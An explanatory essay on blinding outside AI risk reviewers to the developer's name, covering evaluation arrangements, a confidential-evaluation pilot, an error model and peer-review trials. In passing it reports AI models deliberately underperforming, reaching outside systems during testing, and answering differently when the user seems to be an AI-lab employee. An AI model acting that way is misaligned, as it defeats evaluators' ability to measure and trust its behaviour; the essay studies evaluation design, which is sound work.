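# Hiding the Developer's Name When Outside Experts Judge the Risk of an AI System

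## How outside experts are asked to judge an AI system's risk, and what can be hidden

In an external risk review, people who do not work for the company that built an AI system (the developer) judge how much harm the system could do. They look mostly at large harms, such as help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and deception of the people running the system. The developer's staff normally test for these before release, and the outsiders check that work or do the parts the staff cannot.

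These outside reviewers almost always know whose system they are judging, and many of them depend on that company for access, money or standing. Other fields withhold information from judges when it might distort their judgment, a practice called blinding. Some scientific journals remove the authors' names from a manuscript before a referee sees it, and in many drug trials neither the patients nor their doctors know who is getting the drug. Whether blinding would make judgments of AI risk more accurate, and what drawbacks it would have, depends a good deal on which information is withheld and from whom, and so on how a review runs.

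### The course of a review

The sponsor of a review, who commissions and pays for it, is often the developer. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry group of AI developers, says a company might commission a review to confirm its own tests, to test the same safety claim with different methods, or to bring in expertise and extra staff. Governments can also start a review. According to PPC Land, a US order of June 2026 set a 30-day period for government review of powerful models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. A private evaluator still needs the developer's cooperation to see a model before its public release.

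According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), outside teams testing GPT-5 received early checkpoints (saved versions of the model from before release), a selection of OpenAI's own test results and, in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, versions both with and without safeguards. Testers need the version without safeguards because they can learn little about what a model knows of pathogens if it refuses to discuss them. Several organisations could also read the model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before it answers, which may be the only place where deliberate underperformance shows. OpenAI shared the selected test results to make the model's improvements concrete, which is useful but can also lead reviewers to absorb the developer's view of the model before they run any tests.

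Sometimes reviewers assess the developer's evidence without running tests themselves. When OpenAI was preparing gpt-oss, a model whose parameters anyone can download, it was concerned that an attacker could retrain the model for biological or cyber attacks, so it did such retraining itself to find the worst case. Few outsiders have the equipment to repeat that, so OpenAI spent several weeks sending reviewers its results and the details of its method, and collecting their recommendations. It changed the procedure in response to some recommendations and published its reasons for rejecting others. In what the Frontier Model Forum calls a holistic review, the reviewer looks for weak inferences in the developer's own risk documents. These documents contain a claim such as "this model cannot meaningfully assist with biological weapons development", the evidence for it, and the assumptions that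 connect the two.

A reviewer can return recommendations, a written opinion or a score. The experts who tried out biological scenarios on GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent for OpenAI filled in surveys, scoring how much the model would help a novice and how much it would help someone like themselves. Other evaluators return measured rates. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, puts the chance that a single attempt gets past the chemical-weapons safeguards at 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. A sponsor could also ask for a forecast, such as the probability that releasing a model leads to a mass-casualty attack within five years. Gray Swan counts what happened in a test it ran, whereas a forecaster has to form a view about attackers, safeguards and how the company will behave, which leaves far more room for the company's name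 to influence the answer.

OpenAI's outside assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and the company reviews and approves what they publish. It says it does this to protect confidentiality and ensure factual accuracy, and the evaluation organisations METR, Apollo Research and Irregular have all published work on its models under this arrangement. The contract excerpts that OpenAI has published go further than that description. They require written approval before any publication, class an assessor's findings from an unreleased model as OpenAI's confidential information, and contain no limit on the grounds for refusal. OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, in money or in free use of its models, though some decline, and no payment depends on the result. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the company added a set of principles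 for assessors, including one that gives it time to fix problems before publication.

### Arrangements in late 2026

Outside review grew quickly in the autumn of 2026. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies that build the most advanced models. According to Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, evaluators at Anthropic would have access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and a right to publish. Anthropic could still redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, but could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, doubted that this distinction would hold in practice and expected redaction to become "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".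 Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, found similar doubts about the evaluators' independence and the state of their science, while Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with them.

On 29 September, President Trump and executives of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: internal controls on the models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports. The Accord created no legal duty and at first had no dates. In early December, the companies agreed to hire their external auditors by 31 December 2026. They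 also promised to set minimum internal standards for the controls by 31 January 2027 and said they would aim to hold the first board review by then. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing any of their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

In both schemes, the reviewer knows who developed the model, because the evaluator works in Anthropic's offices and Meta hires the auditor. Hiding the developer's name would require a third party to choose the reviewers, pass material between them and the developer, and keep the names confidential. As reported, neither scheme includes such a third party.

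### How knowing the developer can bend a judgment

Deference means giving a developer's claims more weight than the evidence supports because of its standing or expertise. Suppose a reviewer in something like the gpt-oss exercise suspects that the company's retraining was too feeble to count as a worst case, then drops the point because the company's engineers surely know best. Perhaps they do. Some trust in people who know more is reasonable, and deference begins only where the trust outruns the reasons for it. (The actual gpt-oss reviewers did press for changes, and got some.)

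A conflict of interest is a stake, such as pay, a future job or continued access, that could pull a reviewer's judgment away from the evidence. Wanting to stay on good terms with the people one works beside can also be such a stake. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that he expects embedded auditors to get a badge, go to the Friday staff drinks and enjoy them, and soon find it hard to criticise people who have almost become friends. Chiodo based this prediction on experience and offered no measurements. Rules on pay, employment and access address such ties without hiding anybody's name.

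Reputational bias occurs when a developer's good or bad name shifts a reviewer's judgment more than the developer's record justifies. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all disclosed in 2026 that models under test had reached outside systems. A reviewer might read two such disclosures, identical in every detail, and see candour in one and carelessness in the other because of the companies' reputations. Unlike deference, this bias can hurt a developer as easily as help it. It is also harder to identify than it sounds, because a company's past conduct is sometimes real evidence about its present system, and some risk questions can't be answered sensibly without knowing about the company.

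Hiding the developer's name most directly addresses deference and reputational bias, because both depend on the reviewer knowing who the developer is. It addresses conflicts of interest less consistently, since a reviewer who cannot tell which company built the model cannot easily favour that company, but may still want to please whoever is paying.

### What one can hide, and from whom

Developer-blind review keeps the developer's name from the reviewer. Something similar already exists for ordinary users. Prolific, a company that recruits people for research, runs blind comparisons of AI models with representative samples of the public, as VentureBeat reported when Google's Gemini 3 came top. These users judge everyday qualities rather than risks such as bioweapons. The UK AI Safety Institute once published results for five language models without naming them, which *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom,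 Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) cites as an example of opaque evaluation. The names were hidden only from readers. The Institute's testers knew which models they were testing, so the omission could not have protected their judgment from bias.

Reviewer anonymity withholds the reviewers' names from the developer, the public or both. It appeals to reviewers who fear that a harsh report will lose them the next invitation, but it doesn't change what they believe about the company. Another reason for it in AI is that the system may respond differently depending on who the reviewer is. Researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. Krywko reports that the differences were small on average, but that when the user appeared to work at an AI lab, the models' answers tended to be more cautious and their reasoning longer and more critical.

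When several reviewers work together, panel anonymity hides their names from one another while they deliberate, so that the others see an eminent panellist's estimate without knowing whose it is. The panel may still know which developer made the model.

All of these practices conceal people or organisations. Evaluators and developers also conceal information, chiefly test questions and model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model). Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, but it names the developer of every model it reports on. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, formalise the conflict between privacy and evaluation. Let $P_M$ be the information that the model's owner wants to keep private and $R_E$ the information that the evaluator requires from the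 owner. There is a privacy problem if the two sets overlap ($P_M \cap R_E \neq \varnothing$), for example because the evaluator needs to see the weights and the owner wants to keep them private. Similarly, let $P_E$ be the information that the evaluator wants to keep private and $R_M$ the information that the owner requires from the evaluator. If $P_E \cap R_M$ is non-empty as well, the problem is mutual. Bucknall and colleagues' list of what an owner may want to protect includes weights, architecture, training data, the exact version of the model and the details of its safeguards, but not the owner's name.

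### Google DeepMind's "double-blind" pilot

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), which announced a new kind of test on behalf of Google DeepMind on 27 August 2026, made it easy to miss the difference between hiding material and hiding names. It compares the problem to an exam. A student who has seen the questions in advance can get full marks without knowing the subject, and so can a model that was trained on a benchmark's questions. Evaluators therefore want to keep their questions secret from the developer, while the developer wants to keep its model's weights secret from everyone. Until then, one side had to give way or rely on a contract.

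Five organisations took part. Google DeepMind supplied the model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, ran the first evaluation. It used questions held in reserve from a benchmark belonging to MLCommons, which no model had ever processed. The Singapore AI Safety Institute ran a second evaluation with its own questions on harmful content in Singapore's context. OpenMined, a nonprofit, provided the software that connected the parties. AVERI is a new think tank. Its founder, Brundage, writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that it aims more to help start the auditing of advanced AI, with some pilot audits along the way, than to serve as the standing auditor. Fortune (2026) reported that its donors include current and former non-executive employees of AI companies.

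*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a test carried out in a secure enclave, a processor that encrypts everything in its memory so that even the owner of the data centre cannot read it. The model's owner and the evaluator first agree to work together, and one of them starts the enclave. Each requests a signed fingerprint of the software running in the enclave and checks that it matches the one they expected. Both then upload their secret material. Each side reads the other's code with the sensitive passages blacked out, and a separate program certifies that those passages use only approved functions, none of which can send data elsewhere. Once both approve, the enclave runs the test and releases the result to one or both of them, as agreed.

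OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that neither AVERI nor the Singapore institute could see the weights, and Google DeepMind could see neither the questions nor the model's responses. The protection was slightly weaker than designed. The evaluators could not inspect or restrict all of Google's code, because some of it was proprietary and too laborious to replace. AVERI knew this and accepted it. The evaluators also relied on Google's own services to sign and verify the enclave's fingerprint. Still, the evaluation was an advance on a 2024 trial between Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, which used only GPT-2, an old public model, and a few rows of an open dataset.

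In a drug trial, "double-blind" means that neither the patient nor the doctor knows which treatment the patient is getting. In the pilot, however, AVERI and the Singapore institute knew they were testing a Google model, Google knew who was testing it, and staff of all the organisations signed the technical report together. A plainer name for the method is mutual-confidentiality evaluation. It guards against leaked questions, which Trask and colleagues have good reason to worry about, but not against deference, conflicts of interest or reputational bias. In the first evaluation, AVERI's own staff judged the model's outputs, and the encryption would not have stopped them from being too easy or too hard on Google.

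## How a developer's name changes a risk estimate, and when hiding it reduces error

Suppose a reviewer has two weeks to test a model and must then estimate the probability that it would give real help to someone building a biological weapon. Knowing who developed the model can affect that estimate both before and after testing. Beforehand, it shapes what the reviewer expects to find, so the initial estimate will be lower if the reviewer defers to the developer than if they distrust it. Afterward, it can affect what the reviewer is willing to report. A reviewer who privately believes the probability is 8% but hopes for another contract may find a plausible justification for reporting 5%.

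A reviewer who sincerely overrates a company needs a different remedy from one who knowingly reports too low a risk. Good evidence gradually corrects the first problem, because a reviewer who expected a careful company will eventually notice if they keep finding flaws. More evidence won't change a report that the reviewer already knows is too low. New rules about who pays the reviewer might, but they wouldn't help someone who sincerely overrates the company. An outsider who sees only the 5% estimate can't tell which problem produced it.

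Uchida (2025), in *What Do Blind Evaluations Reveal?*, uses scores from a neuroscience conference to split the effect of a name into four parts. When a reviewer gives different scores to two submissions with the same content but different authors, the gap can come from correct inference from the author's group to the paper's quality, mistaken beliefs about that quality, other aims (such as favouring an author who would give a lively talk), or a remainder that includes plain dislike. Mistaken beliefs are errors of expectation, while other aims and dislike distort the score whatever the reviewer believes about quality, much as self-interest would. The drawback of blinding is that it also prevents correct inference, which is a legitimate use of the name.

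### The name as evidence

Developers seem to differ in how careful they are, so a developer's name can help a reviewer estimate risk. If all developers were equally careful, their names could only mislead, and sponsors should always hide them. In Gray Swan's tests, a single attempt got past the chemical-weapons safeguards about four times as often on Google DeepMind's model as on OpenAI's. Two models are too few to show how much of that gap is due to the companies and how much to those particular systems, but a reviewer guessing about each company's next model would be wrong to ignore it.

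A good record can even be better evidence than the reviewer's own reading. Ballantyne and Celniker (2024), in *No Peeking*, a defence of blind peer review, give the example of an author 95% of whose past papers are good, judged by a reviewer who can't tell good papers from bad that reliably. Going by the record would then produce better decisions than going by a blind reading alone. Put the reviewer's reliability at 80%, for good and bad papers alike. A negative verdict raises the chance that the paper is bad only from 5% to about 17%, so the reviewer should still bet on its being good. (In a risk review, a 17% chance that a system is dangerous may be quite enough reason to hold it back.)

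Ballantyne and Celniker nevertheless think that reviewers should not use such records, because a reviewer may have a reliable record without knowing that it is reliable. Topics, methods and teams change from one paper to the next, and some researchers lower their standards after promotion. The public record also leaves out failed projects. AI developers raise the same problems, because their staff and training methods change quickly and outsiders often learn of their failures only when the company discloses them. A company that made less effort to find escapes from its test environments would have had fewer to report in 2026. But Ballantyne and Celniker's conclusion that a reviewer can never know when to trust a record seems too strong here, because some outside organisations run the same tests on many developers' models and publish the results.

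### A simple model of the error

A simple mathematical model with made-up numbers can illustrate how much the name must distort estimates before hiding it is worthwhile.

In this model, every AI system has a true risk score, in points. (For very small probabilities the scale would have to be logarithmic, so that one point might mean a tenfold difference.) Developers' average scores vary around the average of all developers with variance $T$, where variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Each developer's systems vary around that developer's own average with variance $S$. The reviewer sees only noisy evidence of the true score, and the noise has variance $N$. The reviewer's error is the average squared distance between the estimate and the true score.

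An informed reviewer with no distortion should combine the evidence with what is normal for that developer. The economist Edmund Phelps worked out how in 1972, for an employer judging a worker from an imperfect test and the average of the worker's group. Onuchic (2022), in *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination*, gives the formula, which with developers in place of groups becomes

$$\text{estimate} = \frac{S}{S+N}\times\text{evidence} + \frac{N}{S+N}\times\text{developer's average}.$$

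The noisier the evidence, the more weight the developer's average gets. Noise in the evidence enters the estimate with the first weight, and the system's departure from its developer's average goes missing with the second, so the error is

$$\frac{S^2N + N^2S}{(S+N)^2} = \frac{SN}{S+N}.$$

A blind reviewer has to fall back on the average of all developers. Systems vary around that average by $T+S$ rather than $S$, and the error is therefore

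$$\frac{(T+S)N}{T+S+N}.$$

This error is larger than the informed reviewer's whenever developers differ and the evidence is imperfect. So without distortion, hiding the name always makes estimates worse in this model.

Now let the informed reviewer be wrong about the developer's average by $b$ points. That mistake reaches the estimate with weight $N/(S+N)$, and the error becomes

$$\frac{SN}{S+N} + \left(\frac{bN}{S+N}\right)^2.$$

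Escudé, Onuchic and colleagues (2025), in *Misperception and Informativeness in Statistical Discrimination*, prove a similar result for a much wider class of cases, using a model of employers who misjudge how skilled a group of workers is. In one of their examples, every worker is either skilled or not, and pay equals the employer's estimate of the chance that the worker is skilled. Average pay reflects the employers' mistaken belief if they learn nothing about individual workers, but matches the actual share of skilled workers if they learn everything, so a group they had overrated ends up with less. By the same logic, better evidence can hurt a developer that reviewers trust too much.

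To find the break-even point, set the distorted reviewer's error equal to the blind reviewer's. The blind reviewer's disadvantage against an undistorted one is $TN^2/[(S+N)(T+S+N)]$. Setting this equal to $(bN/(S+N))^2$ and solving for $b$ gives

$$b^2 = \frac{T(S+N)}{T+S+N}.$$

With $T=S=N=1$ and no distortion, the blind reviewer's error is 0.667 and the informed reviewer's is 0.5. Blinding reduces error once the distortion $b$ exceeds about 0.82. With noisier evidence ($N=4$), the errors rise to 1.33 and 0.8, and the threshold for $b$ rises to about 0.91. In both cases, the typical distance between a developer's average and the general average (the square root of $T$) is 1, so blinding starts to reduce error when the distortion is about as large as the real spread between developers.

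The right-hand side of the break-even formula is also the uncertainty that a blind reviewer still has about the developer's average after seeing the evidence. An informed reviewer treats that average as known, but their view of it may be distorted. Hiding the name reduces error when this distortion is larger than the blind reviewer's uncertainty. Where developers differ much more than their own systems do, decent evidence about a system reveals a good deal about its developer, so hiding the name can reduce error even when the distortion is well below the real spread between developers. With $T=4$ and $S=N=1$, that spread is 2 points, but hiding the name reduces error once the distortion exceeds about 1.15 points.

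At the conference Uchida studied, blind scores predicted later citations about as well as scores given with names visible. We would expect this if the information in the names roughly offset the distortion they caused, or if both were small.

### When the reviewer shades the report

Self-interest works differently. Let $c$ be the number of points by which the reviewer shades the report after forming an estimate. No weight shrinks it, so the informed reviewer's error is now

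$$\frac{SN}{S+N} + \left(\frac{bN}{S+N} + c\right)^2.$$

Suppose the reviewer shades the estimate only for this company, so hiding the name removes all of $c$. The table gives the smallest distortion of each kind, acting alone, at which blinding starts to reduce error when $T=S=1$.

| Noise in the evidence ($N$) | Wrong expectation ($b$) | Shaded report ($c$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
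| 1 | 0.82 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 0.91 | 0.73 |

The middle column hardly changes because noisier evidence makes the name more informative but also gives a wrong expectation more influence, and the two effects nearly cancel. The last column changes a lot. When the evidence is precise, the name adds almost no information, so even slight shading makes named review the worse choice. Better tests therefore address deference well, but they don't address shading by a reviewer who wants to be invited back.

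The model adds the two kinds of distortion together and then squares the sum. With $T=S=N=1$, an expectation 0.4 points too low gives an error of 0.54, and a report shaded down by 0.3 points gives 0.59. Both errors are below the blind reviewer's 0.667, but a reviewer with both faults has an error of 0.75. The distortions can also cancel by luck, as when someone expects 0.6 points too much risk and then shades the report down by 0.3, which leaves no bias.

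This assumes that the shading depends on knowing the company. Suppose instead that the reviewer also shades blind reports, to please whoever is paying, and that the name creates no wrong expectation. The error is then $0.667 + c^2$ for blind review and $0.5 + c^2$ for named review, so hiding the name increases error by removing useful information.

### What the model leaves out

The most obvious simplification is that $b$ is the same for every developer. If it varies, the average of $b^2$ replaces $b^2$ in the formula, so opposite mistakes don't cancel. Reviewers who think half the developers are one point safer than they are, and the other half one point more dangerous, have an average distortion of zero, but with $T=S=N=1$ their error is still 0.75. They would also score two systems a full point apart on identical evidence if they misjudged two equally careful developers in opposite directions.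 Blinding always removes that unequal treatment, even when it raises the total error.

How much a developer's name distorts a risk estimate may also depend on which other developers the expert has in mind. In *Choosing and Using Information in Evaluation Decisions* (Coffman, Kostyshak and Saygin, 2025), online participants judged whether candidates had passed a threshold on a maths and science test, knowing what share of men and of women had passed. When 60% of the men had passed, participants rated a man more favourably if only 40% of the women had passed than if 60% had, although the women's results were irrelevant to his. Women got the same benefit when the shares were reversed. Experts might likewise judge a moderately careful AI developer more favourably if they are also thinking of a notoriously careless one.

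The same experiment casts doubt on the assumption that both reviewers see the same evidence. Participants could buy up to five informative but imperfect clues about each candidate at five cents apiece. They bought none in nearly a quarter of cases, and their first impressions in those cases were more biased on average. Participants who had to look at all five clues misclassified 16% of candidates, compared with 25% for those who could choose when to stop. Participants also stayed more optimistic after a bad clue if the candidate's group had the advantage. They were members of the public making small bets, so the percentages are weak evidence about weapons experts. But a reviewer who trusts a company could easily stop testing early, which in the model makes $N$ larger where $b$ is already large. A sponsor could limit this without hiding names by fixing the minimum set of tests in advance.

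The formula also counts overestimates and underestimates of risk equally. A blind reviewer pulls every estimate towards the general average, and so underestimates the risk of systems from the riskiest developers. With $T=S=1$, the blind estimate for a developer two points riskier than average is too low by about 0.67 points when $N=1$ and by 1.33 when $N=4$. If clearing a dangerous system is much worse than delaying a safe one, this is a serious drawback that the average error does not show.

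The model also leaves out human inconsistency, which strengthens the case for blinding. Its reviewers always apply the right weights. In a hiring model by Diana Jue-Rajasingh, Felipe Csaszar and Michael Jensen, as summarised in Rice Business' *Discrimination Isn't Just Unethical, It's Inefficient*, decisions improve when managers ignore statistics linking productivity to race and gender. Managers' inconsistency contributes more to this result than either biased interpretation or an uncertain environment. Similarly, someone reviewing an AI system who gives a company's record heavy weight one week and none the next could make worse use of the name than the reviewers in the model do, even without systematic bias.

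### When developers respond to the rules

The analysis so far has left out how the developer responds to review. A company that knows how reviewers will treat it may put more or less work into making its system safe. *Subjective Performance and the Value of Blind Evaluation* (Taylor and Yildirim, 2011) models this kind of response and applies the model to academic refereeing and character evidence in criminal trials. An agent of high or low ability works on a project. An evaluator then gets an imperfect signal of the project's quality and accepts or rejects it. The evaluator decides beforehand whether to see the agent's ability (informed review) or not (blind review), but cannot commit in advance to a standard for acceptance.

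That inability to commit matters because the agent has already chosen how much effort to put in by the time the project arrives, so the evaluator judges the project only on its likely quality. Under informed review, only able agents get the benefit of the doubt. Taylor and Yildirim show that the resulting standards are too lenient for able agents and too strict for less able ones, compared with standards that balance good selection against good incentives. Able agents can put in less effort, and less able agents may not find hard work worthwhile. Blind review holds everyone to one standard, which often gives better incentives but ignores information that would help to pick the best projects.

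The evaluator does better with informed review when most agents have low ability, when acceptance is worth little to them, or when the signal of quality is imprecise. Blind review is better in the opposite cases. *First Impression Biases in the Performing Arts* (Droege, 2019) explains the first and third conditions. In a weak pool, finding the good projects matters more than motivating agents, and when the signal is imprecise, knowing the agent's ability adds a lot of information.

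The evaluator in this model has no prejudice and no stake in the agent's success, so both $b$ and $c$ are zero. Under those conditions, blinding could never be the better choice in the error model, but it can be here because it changes how hard people work. In both models, the name is most useful when the evidence is poor.

Taylor and Yildirim's conditions conflict when applied to AI. The high value a release can have for a developer favours blind review, but the weak evidence about rare catastrophes favours informed review. Their evaluator can also reject, whereas OpenAI's outside reviewers have mostly returned recommendations and scores. A developer has less reason to change its behaviour for a reviewer who cannot stop a release.

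Some later work is more favorable to letting reviewers know whose work they are judging. The baseline model in *You should reject this paper* (2024) treats a top economics journal as an evaluator that faces the same authors repeatedly. In that model, the journal should set a lower bar for economists it already rates highly.

Droege, by contrast, includes prejudice in a model of orchestra auditions. The evaluator values both ability and the quality of the performance, but subtracts a fixed amount if the applicant is a woman. This penalty reflects taste rather than belief, so a better performance doesn't remove it, and it behaves more like $c$ than like $b$. In an informed audition, the evaluator receives a CV that reveals both ability and gender, and cannot promise to use only the information about ability. A developer's name has the same drawback because it conveys both the company's record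 and its reputation. Above a certain level of prejudice, even the evaluator prefers a blind audition, because able women then have a reason to prepare properly and weak applicants stay away.

That result holds when performance reliably reflects effort. If poorly prepared applicants can perform well by luck, weak applicants may audition anyway. When luck matters enough and few applicants are able, even a heavily prejudiced evaluator benefits from seeing the CV. Droege notes that the model also fits an orchestra where unprejudiced managers choose the form of audition and someone else, who may be prejudiced, does the hiring. Similarly, in external review of AI, a sponsor sets the terms and a reviewer makes the judgment. But the sponsor is often the developer, and a developer with a flattering reputation has little reason to choose blind review.

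## What trials of author-blind peer review found

How much blinding helps depends on how much names distort judgments, and most measurements of that distortion come from academic publishing. Since the 1980s, editors and conference organisers have run trials that compare blind reviewers with informed ones, who see the authors' names. These trials provide good evidence that names affect ratings. Few of them have tested whether blind ratings are more accurate, because that requires an independent measure of the papers' quality, but people often cite the trials in support of both claims.

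Ratings can become less biased without becoming more accurate. They are less biased if equally good papers get closer scores on average, whoever wrote them, and more accurate if the scores are closer to the papers' true quality. For example, scoring each paper by coin toss would remove bias, but the scores would be unrelated to quality.

### The same paper under different names

Vernon Smith, who won the Nobel memorial prize in economics in 2002, wrote a finance paper with Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same university. Smith had about 54,000 citations and Inoua had 42. Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, sent the paper to reviewers for a finance journal with only Smith's name on it, only Inoua's, or no name at all. (Smith and Inoua are also among the study's authors.)

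The experimenters invited 3,299 researchers and received 534 reports. The cleanest comparison uses the 313 reports from reviewers whose invitation named no author, since the author's identity could not have affected their decision to review. Of those who then saw Smith's name on the manuscript, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 65% of those who saw Inoua's. About 21% wanted to accept Smith's version without changes, compared with 2% for each of the other versions. Reviewers also rated Smith's version higher on all six of the publisher's standard questions, including whether the data supported the conclusions and whether the figures and tables were appropriate.

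The reports were anonymous, so reviewers could not win Smith's favour by writing a kind one, which suggests deference rather than self-interest. It is less clear how much of the deference was a mistake. A laureate's record is real evidence about a new paper, and 48% is not necessarily the correct rejection rate. But it is hard to see why a Nobel prize should improve anyone's opinion of a table they can see for themselves. The experiment used only one paper and an extreme contrast between names, so a typical effect is probably much smaller.

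Some invitations named the author, and this changed who took part. Of the people who replied, 38.5% accepted when the invitation named Smith, 28.5% when it named Inoua, and 31% when it named nobody. Reviewers who saw Inoua's name before accepting judged the paper less harshly than those who first saw it on the manuscript, so Inoua's disadvantage compared with blind review was no longer statistically significant. A sponsor who lets experts choose which AI developer to review could get a similarly self-selected group.

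In 2016, Kanu Okike, a surgeon in Hawaii, and colleagues fabricated a study of communication during surgery and submitted it, with an orthopaedics journal's cooperation, under the names of two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons. According to Retraction Watch's *Reviewers may rate papers differently when blinded to authors' identities*, the 62 reviewers who saw the names recommended acceptance 19 percentage points more often than the 57 who did not. They also scored the paper about one point higher on ten-point scales. No reviewer saw the manuscript under an obscure name, so this trial alone cannot separate the effect of fame from the effect of seeing any name.

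In an older and more notorious experiment, the psychologists Douglas Peters and Stephen Ceci resubmitted twelve published papers by prestigious authors to the same journals under invented names and institutions. The journals recognised three and rejected eight of the other nine, often citing serious flaws in the methods. The experiment is weaker evidence than its reputation suggests because it had no comparison group of papers resubmitted under their original names, some of which would surely have been rejected too. When a machine-learning conference sent some submissions through two parallel committees, the results implied that repeating the selection would accept only 38% to 64% of the papers accepted the first time.

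### Trials on real submissions

Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, tested how much authors' names matter across a normal set of submissions, which a fabricated or hand-picked paper can't show. At a computer science conference on web search and data mining, they randomly split the reviewers into a blind group and an informed group, and assigned two from each group to each of the 500 papers.

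They then asked how likely an informed reviewer was to recommend acceptance, given the blind reviewers' scores. The odds were 1.63 times as high if the paper had a famous author (someone with at least three earlier papers at the conference and 100 publications overall), 1.58 times as high for a top university, and 2.10 times as high for a top company (Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook). If a paper by unknown authors had a 30% chance of a favourable review, an equally good paper would have a 41% chance with a famous author and a 47% chance with an author from a top company. The company result is the most suggestive for AI, because Google, Microsoft and Facebook's parent, Meta, all now build AI systems.

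These figures may be too high. Reviewers bid for the papers they reviewed, so informed reviewers could pick a paper because they admired its authors. They bid for about a fifth fewer papers than blind reviewers did, and favoured papers from top universities and companies. The blind scores are also a noisy measure of quality, since the correlation between two blind reviewers' scores for the same paper was only 0.38. If famous authors do write better papers, the blind scores would capture only part of the difference, and the rest would look like favouritism. *The role of author identities in peer review*, which surveys this literature, also points to published concerns about the trial's design and methods.

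After reviewers submitted their scores, the organisers showed everyone the authors' names and let the reviewers discuss the papers. Reviewers who had scored blind then changed 41 scores and informed reviewers changed 32, a difference that could be due to chance. This is mildly encouraging for any procedure that reveals a developer's name after a blind judgment, because revealing the names did not lead to a large increase in revisions. However, Tomkins and colleagues compared only the number and size of the changes and did not test whether they favoured famous authors.

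A journal trial avoided the bidding problem. Fox, Meyer and Aimé (2023), in *Double-blind peer review affects reviewer ratings and editor decisions*, randomly assigned about 3,700 submissions to the journal *Functional Ecology* over three years to be reviewed with authors' names hidden or shown. Editors sent 1,432 of them to reviewers. When names were hidden, papers got lower ratings on average and editors invited fewer of them for revision. These declines were among papers by authors from richer and more English-speaking countries. Authors from poorer countries did about equally well either way, so showing names had helped authors from richer countries rather than hurt those from poorer ones. Hiding names had these effects even though many of the blind reviewers guessed who the authors were.

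The trial could not show why reviewers favoured those countries. Fox (2023), in *Double-anonymous review is an effective way of combating status bias*, suspects that a wealthy country influences reviewers much as a prestigious university does. More people agreed to review a paper when they did not know whose it was, though Fox had worried that fewer would. This cut the average time to a decision by about three and a half days. Some journals let authors choose whether to be anonymous, but Fox expects this to do little, because the authors who gain most from their names are the least likely to hide them. Well-regarded AI developers would have the same incentive to keep their names visible.

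The US National Institutes of Health found a similar pattern in grant applications. *An experimental test of the effects of redacting grant applicant identifiers* (Nakamura, Mann and colleagues, 2021) compared reviewers' scores for standard and redacted versions of 400 applications from Black investigators, 400 matched applications from White investigators and 400 randomly chosen applications from White investigators. Redaction roughly halved the racial gap by lowering White applicants' scores, while Black applicants' scores stayed about the same. Part of this effect may come from the editing itself, because an application that relies on the applicants' track record loses some of its argument when identifying details are removed. The same might happen to an AI developer's risk document.

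Authors from the most prestigious institutions do not always benefit most from being identified. In a trial at the *American Economic Review* in the late 1980s, Rebecca Blank randomly assigned 1,498 papers to blind or informed review. Authors at middling institutions did better when reviewers knew their identities, while those at the very top and the bottom did about equally well either way. Uchida found something similar at the neuroscience conference, where blinding hurt applicants from institutions ranked 6th to 20th the most, although the differences between these narrower bands were not statistically significant.

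### Why some trials found no effect

Okike told Retraction Watch that several earlier randomised trials, including some published in JAMA in 1998, had found no bias when reviewers knew who had written a paper. This is partly because those trials often measured the quality of the reviews rather than how favourable they were. In one of them, Fiona Godlee and colleagues sent reviewers a paper with eight planted weaknesses. The reviewers found about two on average, whether or not they knew who had written it.

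In Okike's trial, famous names made reviewers more generous but did not change how many mistakes they caught. The fabricated manuscript contained five subtle errors, and both informed and blind reviewers found fewer than one on average. With so few errors found in either group, the trial could hardly have detected a difference in how carefully they read, but it gave no sign that hiding a name makes people read more closely.

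However, reviews improved at the *Finnish Medical Journal* after it hid authors' names, according to a before-and-after comparison in *Peer reviewers' willingness to review, their recommendations and quality of reviews*. The overall distribution of recommendations did not change significantly. The journal did not randomise, so something else that changed between the two periods could explain the improvement.

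The size of the effect also depends on how much the name means to the reviewer. Few authors are as well known as a Nobel laureate, so an average over all submissions can hide a large advantage for those who are. At the web search conference, blind and informed reviewers gave nearly the same average score, even though informed reviewers favoured well-known authors and institutions. Weaker cues, such as an author's country, have smaller effects. *The role of geographic bias in knowledge diffusion* describes an experiment in which readers scored research abstracts from 0 to 100 after the experimenters had switched the apparent country of origin. When an abstract seemed to come from a rich country, readers rated its evidence 1.35 points stronger, a difference that could be chance, but they rated the abstract 4.5 points more relevant.

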